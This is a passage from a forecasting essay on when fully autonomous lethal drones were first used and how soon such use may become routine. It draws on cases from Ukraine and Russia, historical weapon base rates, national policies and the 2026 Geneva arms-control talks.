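Russia's V2U drone is the most important case, because it is older than the AI version of the Molniya. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the drone has a three-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 80 kilometres, and there are signs that Russia had sent several at once. The article also mentions 3G modems that might let an operator control the drone over a mobile phone network, which seems to conflict with the headline. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine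 in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He says such a drone needs no specific target, and an operator can tell it to fly in some direction until it sees the first warehouse. An order like that would make the V2U autonomous under every definition.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, two months before the deaths. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister quoted by Meduza. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukrainian interceptors on autopilot have shot down Russian Shahed attack drones, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, but Shaheds have nobody on board.

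The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) described both sides as still racing to develop such drones. Beskrestnov sees a gradual progression from the Lancet, a loitering munition with some AI features, to the V2U and then the Molniya, and expects the Shahed to follow (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also describes Russia as moving towards autonomous decisions in small steps. If each software update automates a little more of the pilot's job, even the people who launched the first autonomous attack may not be able to say when it happened.

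### Why proof is so hard to get

When tanks were first used in battle, everyone nearby could see that they were tanks. The usual witnesses to a drone strike can't see whether the drone was autonomous, because that depends on what its software did in the last seconds of flight. A victim sees it dive and explode, as a piloted drone would.

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own targets. A drone can fly to fixed coordinates with no link and no ability to choose anything, as the V-1 did in 1944. A Jetson Orin module doesn't prove it either, because the module can also be used to navigate. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported one in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, but that doesn't show that the missile picks its own targets. The Zaporizhzhia case differs because of the drone's code. If the software held a list of things to look for and attack, the drone was built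 to do some choosing.

But outsiders have had to rely on the Ukrainian specialists' account of what the code contains. The New York Times saw two other drones from the same campaign and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The published accounts also don't make it quite clear whether the readable module came from that drone or from one that failed to explode nearby.

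Evidence of this kind may become rarer. Beskrestnov said that one AI Molniya, which Ukraine brought down over Zaporizhzhia, had a separate circuit to blow it up if someone opened the top cover (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026)). Encrypting the module would be an even simpler way to prevent others from examining it.

An attacker may have no better record of a strike than the victim. Piloted drones leave video and operator logs, but a drone without a link to its operator may leave neither, as Small Wars Journal notes. A recovered drone may still have images in its memory, though most attack drones destroy themselves when they hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore slightly overstates the problem in saying that nobody can check afterwards what a drone saw or aimed at once jamming has cut it off.

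The sources also have their own motives. Most of what is publicly known about Russia's AI drones comes from Ukraine, which gains sympathy by showing that Russian machines kill civilians unsupervised and has reason to stay silent about its own test. Drone makers want to sell autonomy without being blamed for it.

### Candidate dates

| What has to have happened | Earliest candidate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
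| A weapon went off against a target nobody had chosen | sea mine, 1855 or earlier | beyond dispute |
| A weapon found and fired at a target while its crew could have stopped it | Phalanx gun, February 1991 | strong, though it fired at a decoy |
| An unsupervised weapon searched an area for a type of equipment | ALARM missile, early 1991 | strong that Britain used it, weaker on how often it chose its own radar |
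| A drone chose a target using a camera and AI | Kargu-2, Libya, between late March and early June 2020 | weak: one ambiguous passage and a denial |
| A drone searched for people using AI and killed some | Ukrainian quadcopters, about mid-2024 | moderate: one named insider with something to sell |
| An AI drone killed people and investigators examined the wreckage | Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | strong that no pilot was involved, moderate that the drone chose its aim point |

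Mid-2024 is probably the best answer for most people who ask when fully autonomous lethal weapons were first used. The true date could easily be earlier, since that test stayed out of the news for two years and someone may have run one before it. July 2026 is the better date for a forecaster who requires wreckage as evidence, though if Ukraine is right about the tests that began in May, the first such attack on the city came up to two months before the one that killed people.

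## What do the base rates imply for autonomous weapons?

A forecaster using the list of past weapons would have expected drones to start killing people on their own a few years before they probably did. It is now more useful to forecast how soon such killings will become routine. Four earlier weapons went from first use to routine use in one to seven years, and a fifth, the atomic bomb, was never used routinely. Given these cases and the war in Ukraine, the chance that some army will be routinely using fully autonomous weapons against people by the end of 2030 is slightly below 50%.

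### Testing the list on a case it left out

The survival curve gives a forecast only after someone picks a demonstration date, and drones that find and attack targets unaided have at least three defensible ones:

- About 1990, when Israel had a working Harpy, the loitering munition that dives on radars.
- About 2003, when the US Air Force was testing LOCAAS, a small winged munition that searched for vehicles with a laser scanner. It was meant to attack them with no operator. The Air Force dropped the programme before any unit had the weapon, and it is debatable whether the flights add up to a full test.
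- About 2018, when the Turkish company STM was promoting the Kargu, a quadcopter with a camera and software for recognising targets.

Fourteen of the 32 new weapons on the list were used in combat within about two years of first working. Counting from 2018, that implies a 44 percent chance of autonomous weapons being used in combat by 2020. The other figures come from the same count.

| Demonstration date | First use by 2020 | By 2024 | By 2026 |
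|---|---|---|---|
| about 1990 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| about 2003 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| about 2018 | 44% | 63% | 63% |

The top two rows don't change because nerve agents are the only weapon on the list that armies waited much more than 15 years to use.

The Ukrainian test of about mid-2024 is the best candidate for the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The lag is six years if counted from 2018, longer than for 19 of the 26 weapons that countries have used. It is 21 years if counted from 2003, and only nerve agents had a longer lag. The list's median lag of about three years would have put first use in 2021 or 2006, too early in both cases, though by only about three years in the first. If the Libyan claim from 2020 were true, the lag from 2018 would be two years, close to the median.

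The 1990 date is the least useful because using it means comparing the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, with one that attacks soldiers. A weapon with the Harpy's function reached combat in early 1991, when Britain fired its ALARM missiles.

Whether the country that tested the weapon was at war matters more than the choice between 2003 and 2018. Turkey was fighting in Syria and against Kurdish militants in 2018, so it probably counts as a country at war. Of the 16 weapons that first worked in a country at war, 75 percent saw combat within two years and 88 percent within six. Of the other 16, 13 percent saw combat within two years and 38 percent within six.

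The list was too early, probably because remote control worked well enough. Between 2003 and 2020, the countries with the best drones mostly fought enemies who could not jam them, so a pilot could watch the video and choose the target. LOCAAS also lost its most obvious targets when Iraq's army collapsed in spring 2003. Under the earlier definitions, these were years with little opportunity.

One weapon can't test a survival curve very well. A forecast of 44 or 63 percent is compatible with either outcome, and only a forecast of something like 95 percent by 2020 would have been clearly wrong.

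### What forecasters said at the time

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of people in the field signed it. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades, and warned that an arms race was almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead. If the Ukrainian test happened as described, the first killing came nine years later. That fits the letter's forecast, although the forecast was about when such weapons could be built, not when an army would use them.

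Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, show how much that distinction matters. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

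Forecasts about information scored highest, averaging 0.95 for sensing, 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.81 for command and control. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in direct view averaged only 0.50. Self-targeting weapons have something in common with both groups, since they are physical weapons but the hard part of making them is information. A 1996 forecast that loitering munitions would home on a tank or other target autonomously was grouped with forecasts about weapons that attack targets out of sight, which averaged 0.75.

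These scores are easier to achieve than they look, because a forecast counted as true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. Kott and Perconti deliberately did not require use in combat, because that depends on politics and on whether a war happens. They also cite a study that required forecasts to get the year roughly right, in which only 14 percent of those made more than ten years ahead succeeded. They could not count the weapons that nobody had forecast. Their result is good evidence that informed people can tell which weapons will exist in 20 years, but it is no evidence of how long those weapons will then go unused.

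Forecasts made closer to the event were hampered more by definitions than by technology. In August 2021, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) asked whether the United States would admit within a year to having used an autonomous drone to identify and attack a person. The drone had to meet a Red Cross definition and run the attack autonomously, and someone with authority had to say so. The organisers closed the question in January 2022 and later voided it.

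In July 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that fully autonomous drones might still be years away (RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025)). One Ukrainian manufacturer says Ukraine had used ten of them a year earlier. Fedorov may not have known about this, or he may have meant a mature weapon that an army could rely on, in which case he could still be right.

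On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people have answered a question from May 2025 about when a member of the G-20 group of large economies will field fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their median is May 2031, and the middle half of their probability falls between April 2029 and July 2037. They give a 7 percent chance that it takes until after 2050.

Russia belongs to the G-20, so if the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 counts, the event came almost five years before the median forecast. It may well not count, because an experimental drone launched at a city is not necessarily a weapon that units hold ready for use. Under a broad definition, the United States has fielded such a weapon since it put automatic guns on its ships around 1980. With the definition this uncertain, the forecast dates would be hard to interpret even if a thousand people had given them, and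 only seventeen did.

### From first use to routine use

After a first use, forecasters still have to predict whether it will happen again, whether a government will admit it, which other states will follow, and whether it will become routine. Earlier weapons provide a rough base rate for the last of these.

| Weapon | First use | When use became routine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | April 1915 | summer 1916, when gas shells were a normal part of bombardments | about 1 year |
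| Tank | September 1916 | August 1918, when British attacks regularly relied on tanks | about 2 years |
| Laser-guided bomb | May 1968 | spring 1972, in the bombing of North Vietnam | about 4 years |
| Armed drone | October 2001 | 2008, when American strikes in Pakistan rose from a handful a year to more than 30 | about 7 years |
| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | never | 81 years so far |

The second attack came within weeks for all five, including the atomic bomb, which the United States used again after three days. A second attack on its own is therefore a poor sign that a weapon will become routine.

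The dates in the third column are judgments. American aircraft dropped many laser-guided bombs on supply routes in Laos before 1972, and counting those would shorten the interval for guided bombs. The interval would be 29 years if it started with Germany's guided glide bomb in 1943. Armed drones fired regularly in Afghanistan long before 2008, but they were a small part of the air war.

In the table, two of the five weapons became routine within two years, three within four years and four within seven. These figures probably overstate how quickly weapons become routine, because people remember the ones that did. Adding the torpedo, which was fired at an enemy in 1877 but used in numbers only in 1894–95, leaves these counts unchanged but raises the total to six.

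Armies can use a weapon routinely before they learn to use it well. The military historian Trevor Dupuy and his research group found in *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, that armies usually needed around 20 years to absorb a new weapon, which means working out the units, tactics and training that get the most from it. Tanks were in routine use by 1918, but it was 1939 and 1940 before Germany's armoured divisions showed what they could do. Guided bombs also took time to absorb. They made up less than a tenth of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Iraq in 1991 and about two thirds in 2003.

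Armies may put drones to use faster than earlier weapons because a software update can reach every unit in days. But commanders still have to learn how far to trust a weapon they can't recall and how to keep their own troops out of its search area, and armies learn such things slowly.

The record of autonomous drone use is thin so far. Activists who want a ban told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones had struck targets independently in select instances, but that there had been no widespread rollout (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). These activists have an incentive to say that the weapons are already common, so this is fairly strong evidence that they aren't.

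### How autonomous drones score on the conditions

We can check whether autonomous drones in late 2026 met the conditions that accompanied quick use or long restraint in past cases.

| Condition | Autonomous drones | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Holder at war | yes, Russia and Ukraine | strongly towards use |
| Enemy can reply in kind | yes, each can | towards restraint, weakly |
| Important new advantage | yes, they work without a radio link | towards use |
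| Substitute | partly | towards restraint |
| Clear line | no | towards use |
| Older ban | no specific one | little effect |
| Number of holders | at least two, probably several | towards use |
| Armed service committed to the weapon | increasingly | towards use |

None of the fifteen weapons coded earlier matches these answers exactly. The closest are the V-2, which Germany used within two years, and the Active Denial System, which the United States took to Afghanistan but never used against anyone. The score therefore favours use, but how strongly is unclear.

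Fear of retaliation looks like the best hope for restraint, but it is a weaker deterrent for autonomous weapons than it was for nerve gas. In the Second World War, each side could avoid a gas attack by not starting one. Ukraine is already being attacked by AI drones, and giving up its own would not stop those attacks. Submarine warfare and the bombing of cities both escalated in this way, once holding back no longer offered protection.

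### Why jamming pushes towards autonomy

Most attack drones depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. A jammer near the target drowns out the link, usually towards the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to the jammer and furthest from the pilot.

The simplest remedy for jamming is to let the pilot mark a target from a distance and have software fly the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that onboard recognition lets drones lock on from up to two kilometres away and reduces the operator's workload. A person still chooses the target. But if jamming cuts the link more than two kilometres out, the pilot never sees a target to mark, and the drone is useless unless its software can look for one. As jamming improves, software has to take over earlier, first steering the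 drone and then choosing the target as well.

Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. The cable limits range, adds weight and can snag, but it lets a person control the drone all the way to the target. This is why the table lists autonomous drones as partly having a substitute. Autonomous drones have the greatest advantage beyond the reach of a cable, or when one operator wants to launch many drones at once.

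LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reports that AI drones are becoming more common in the war and that jamming may be losing its effect. It also discusses using dummy targets to deceive the drones. If cheap decoys fool the software more often than they fool a pilot, armies will have a practical reason to keep pilots, apart from any legal or moral one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether. That seems more likely for distant targets such as fuel depots than for trenches, where an army's own soldiers may be a few hundred metres away.

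### Where Ukraine, Russia and the United States stand

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target at the final stage, but also that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements may be accurate, since the prohibition may be an instruction to units, which is easier to change than a law. Geneva Call's guidelines, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), which draw on Ukrainian military documents, already define a drone that detects, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

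The rule is under pressure from within the Ukrainian government. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently (Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026)). Such drones could still wait for permission to attack. In October, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026)) that people still decided whether to attack, though the same report described drones that find, follow and destroy a target by themselves.

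Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human check is an illusion, because operators gain little from overruling the software even when they are right, and so defer to it. This worry is reasonable when someone approves dozens of targets an hour, but less convincing when a pilot has one drone and two minutes of video. Even a person who approves nearly everything can still stop an attack on an ambulance.

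Russia has announced no comparable rule. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it has argued in Geneva that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that states must weigh humanitarian concerns against national defence.

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them clearly. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase into law and explain it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would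 also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

A drone with no antenna could not meet those requirements, because nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. Read literally, the draft would deny American forces a design that jamming encourages. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and lawyers would probably find a way to reconcile the two instructions. They still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The office that would test these weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

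The US executive branch is moving towards greater military use of AI and autonomy. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected a Pentagon drone programme to force early choices about lethal autonomy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver (2026), *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

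The Pentagon plans to name a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass any.

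"Autonomous" is a loose term here, since much of the command's equipment will be cheap, remotely piloted drones. The command still matters. Legro attributed the non-use of gas in the Second World War to armies' dislike of it, whereas autonomous weapons are about to get a headquarters, a budget and, under the same plan, robotics careers across the armed forces.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

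CCW member states met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, hoped they would agree to negotiate a binding treaty that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 of the 128 members as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

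In September an expert group had already adopted a weaker draft that no longer required a person to check a target before a strike, according to УНН's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his account of the drafts is specific. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

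In the early hours of Saturday, the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open. Russia still objected. By about half past three, the wording had changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" and no longer included prohibitions and restrictions. The conference agreed to this version. An expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

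The United States preferred voluntary norms, but the last objections that Løvold records came from Russia. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, and the Red Cross regretted that it contained no clear mandate to negotiate. No binding rule can come out of the CCW before the end of 2028. By then more than four years will have passed since the Ukrainian test, and three of the five weapons in the table of first and routine use had become routine within the same length of time.

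### Can restraint still form?

Gas is a precedent for restraint because governments banned it only after their armies had used it routinely. A weapon can therefore still be limited after its first use, or even after routine use. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* reports that Matthijs Maas, who surveyed military AI in a 2025 book, thinks military AI is "at a crossroads" and that rules could follow deployment or a public stigma.

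Ukraine's behaviour gives this some support. According to Small Wars Journal, its test was a one-off, even though the country was under heavy attack and had the technology. States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with land mines in 1997.

A ban on software that searches for people might hold better than a general ban on autonomous weapons. The general ban has no clear boundary, since it would cover ship guns and radar-hunting missiles. The narrower rule is simpler and would still allow those weapons. Investigators could also sometimes check whether it had been broken. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators in the Zaporizhzhia case found unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage. If such software listed people as targets, it would be hard to give an innocent explanation.

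However, gas was easy to give up because it had achieved little, while autonomy becomes more valuable whenever the enemy improves its jamming. An army can also add people to a drone's target list in minutes and delete them before an inspection. Encrypting the software would hide the breach.

A treaty written without Russia and the United States would mostly bind countries that weren't going to use autonomous weapons. On Metaculus, 48 forecasters put the chance that the United States signs a treaty banning them before 2031 at 5 percent (*Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*, 2021). The same page lists an 80 percent chance that small autonomous killer drones kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. If both forecasts are roughly right, criminals and terrorists will probably be using the weapons before the United States agrees to ban them.

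The pessimists have the better argument for the next few years. Armies are unlikely to give up drones that find fuel depots or vehicles while those drones are helping them in a war. A limit on drones that hunt people is more plausible, but the precedent of poison gas suggests that it would come after the war, once armies know what they would be giving up.

### Three forecasts

The forecasts below use the draft CCW definition of an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. They run from 5 December 2026, and each is a base rate adjusted by judgment.

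**Will a third deadly attack by such a weapon become public by 31 December 2027?** The two known cases are the Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia attack. If attacks come at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one more by that date is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of further attacks and e is about 2.718.

- Counting from the Ukrainian test, one further deadly attack has become public in about 2.4 years, or 0.41 a year. Over the next 1.07 years that gives an expected number of 0.44 and a chance of 36 percent.
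- Counting from May 2026, when Russia reportedly began testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia, there has been one in about seven months, or 1.7 a year. The expected number is 1.8 and the chance is 83 percent.

The later start is closer to current conditions. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from several attacks, not only the deadly one. A ceasefire, better encryption or official silence could each keep a third case from becoming public. A fair range is 60 to 85 percent.

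**Will a government say by 31 December 2028 that its own forces have killed people with such a weapon?** Stigmatised weapons are a better comparison than the tank, which Britain announced within days of first using it, or the atomic bomb, which the United States announced within hours, because both countries were proud of those weapons. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria all used gas after the 1925 ban, and none admitted it within four and a half years of starting, which is roughly the time from the Ukrainian test to the deadline. With no admissions in four cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 17 percent.

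Counting from July 2026 doesn't change this figure, because none of the four admitted it sooner either. The choice of reference class matters far more. Using the tank, the atomic bomb and Israel's laser, which Israel made public within about a year, would give (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80 percent. Autonomous weapons are less hated than gas, and Ukraine might announce a success, but it would have to drop its rule first, and Russia has little reason to disclose anything. Together, these considerations suggest 15 to 35 percent.

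**By 31 December 2030, will one state's forces have used such weapons against people in at least ten attacks a month for three consecutive months?** "Against people" means people were among the intended targets, so the attack on the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would not count.

- Counting from mid-2024, the deadline falls after six and a half years. Some 2.4 years have passed without routine use, by which time gas and tanks were already routine. Of the three weapons left, only the laser-guided bomb became routine in time, which gives 33 percent.
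- Counting from July 2026, the deadline falls after four and a half years. Three of all five weapons became routine by then, which gives 60 percent.

The later start gives the higher chance because it leaves out two years in which the weapon could have spread but didn't. The earlier start fits the question better, since only the Ukrainian test was aimed at people. The estimate from the earlier start rests on three cases, one of which missed the deadline by about six months. Dating routine use of armed drones to 2007 instead of 2008 would raise that estimate from 33 percent to 67 percent.

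Jamming, the lack of a clear line and the number of holders raise the estimate, while the availability of cable-guided drones and the reluctance to let software hunt people lower it. The estimate ranges from 30 to 60 percent.

| Question | Clock starts mid-2024 | Clock starts 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third deadly attack public by end of 2027 | 36% | 83% | 60–85% |
| Government admits killing people by end of 2028 | 17% | 17% | 15–35% |
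| Routine use against people by end of 2030 | 33% | 60% | 30–60% |

All three estimates assume that the war in Ukraine, or another war between armies with many drones, continues for at least part of the period. War was the best predictor of first use among the past weapons, and ten attacks a month are hardly possible without one. If the fighting in Ukraine stopped in early 2027 and no similar war replaced it, the chance of routine use by 2030 would fall below its range, perhaps to 10 or 15 percent.
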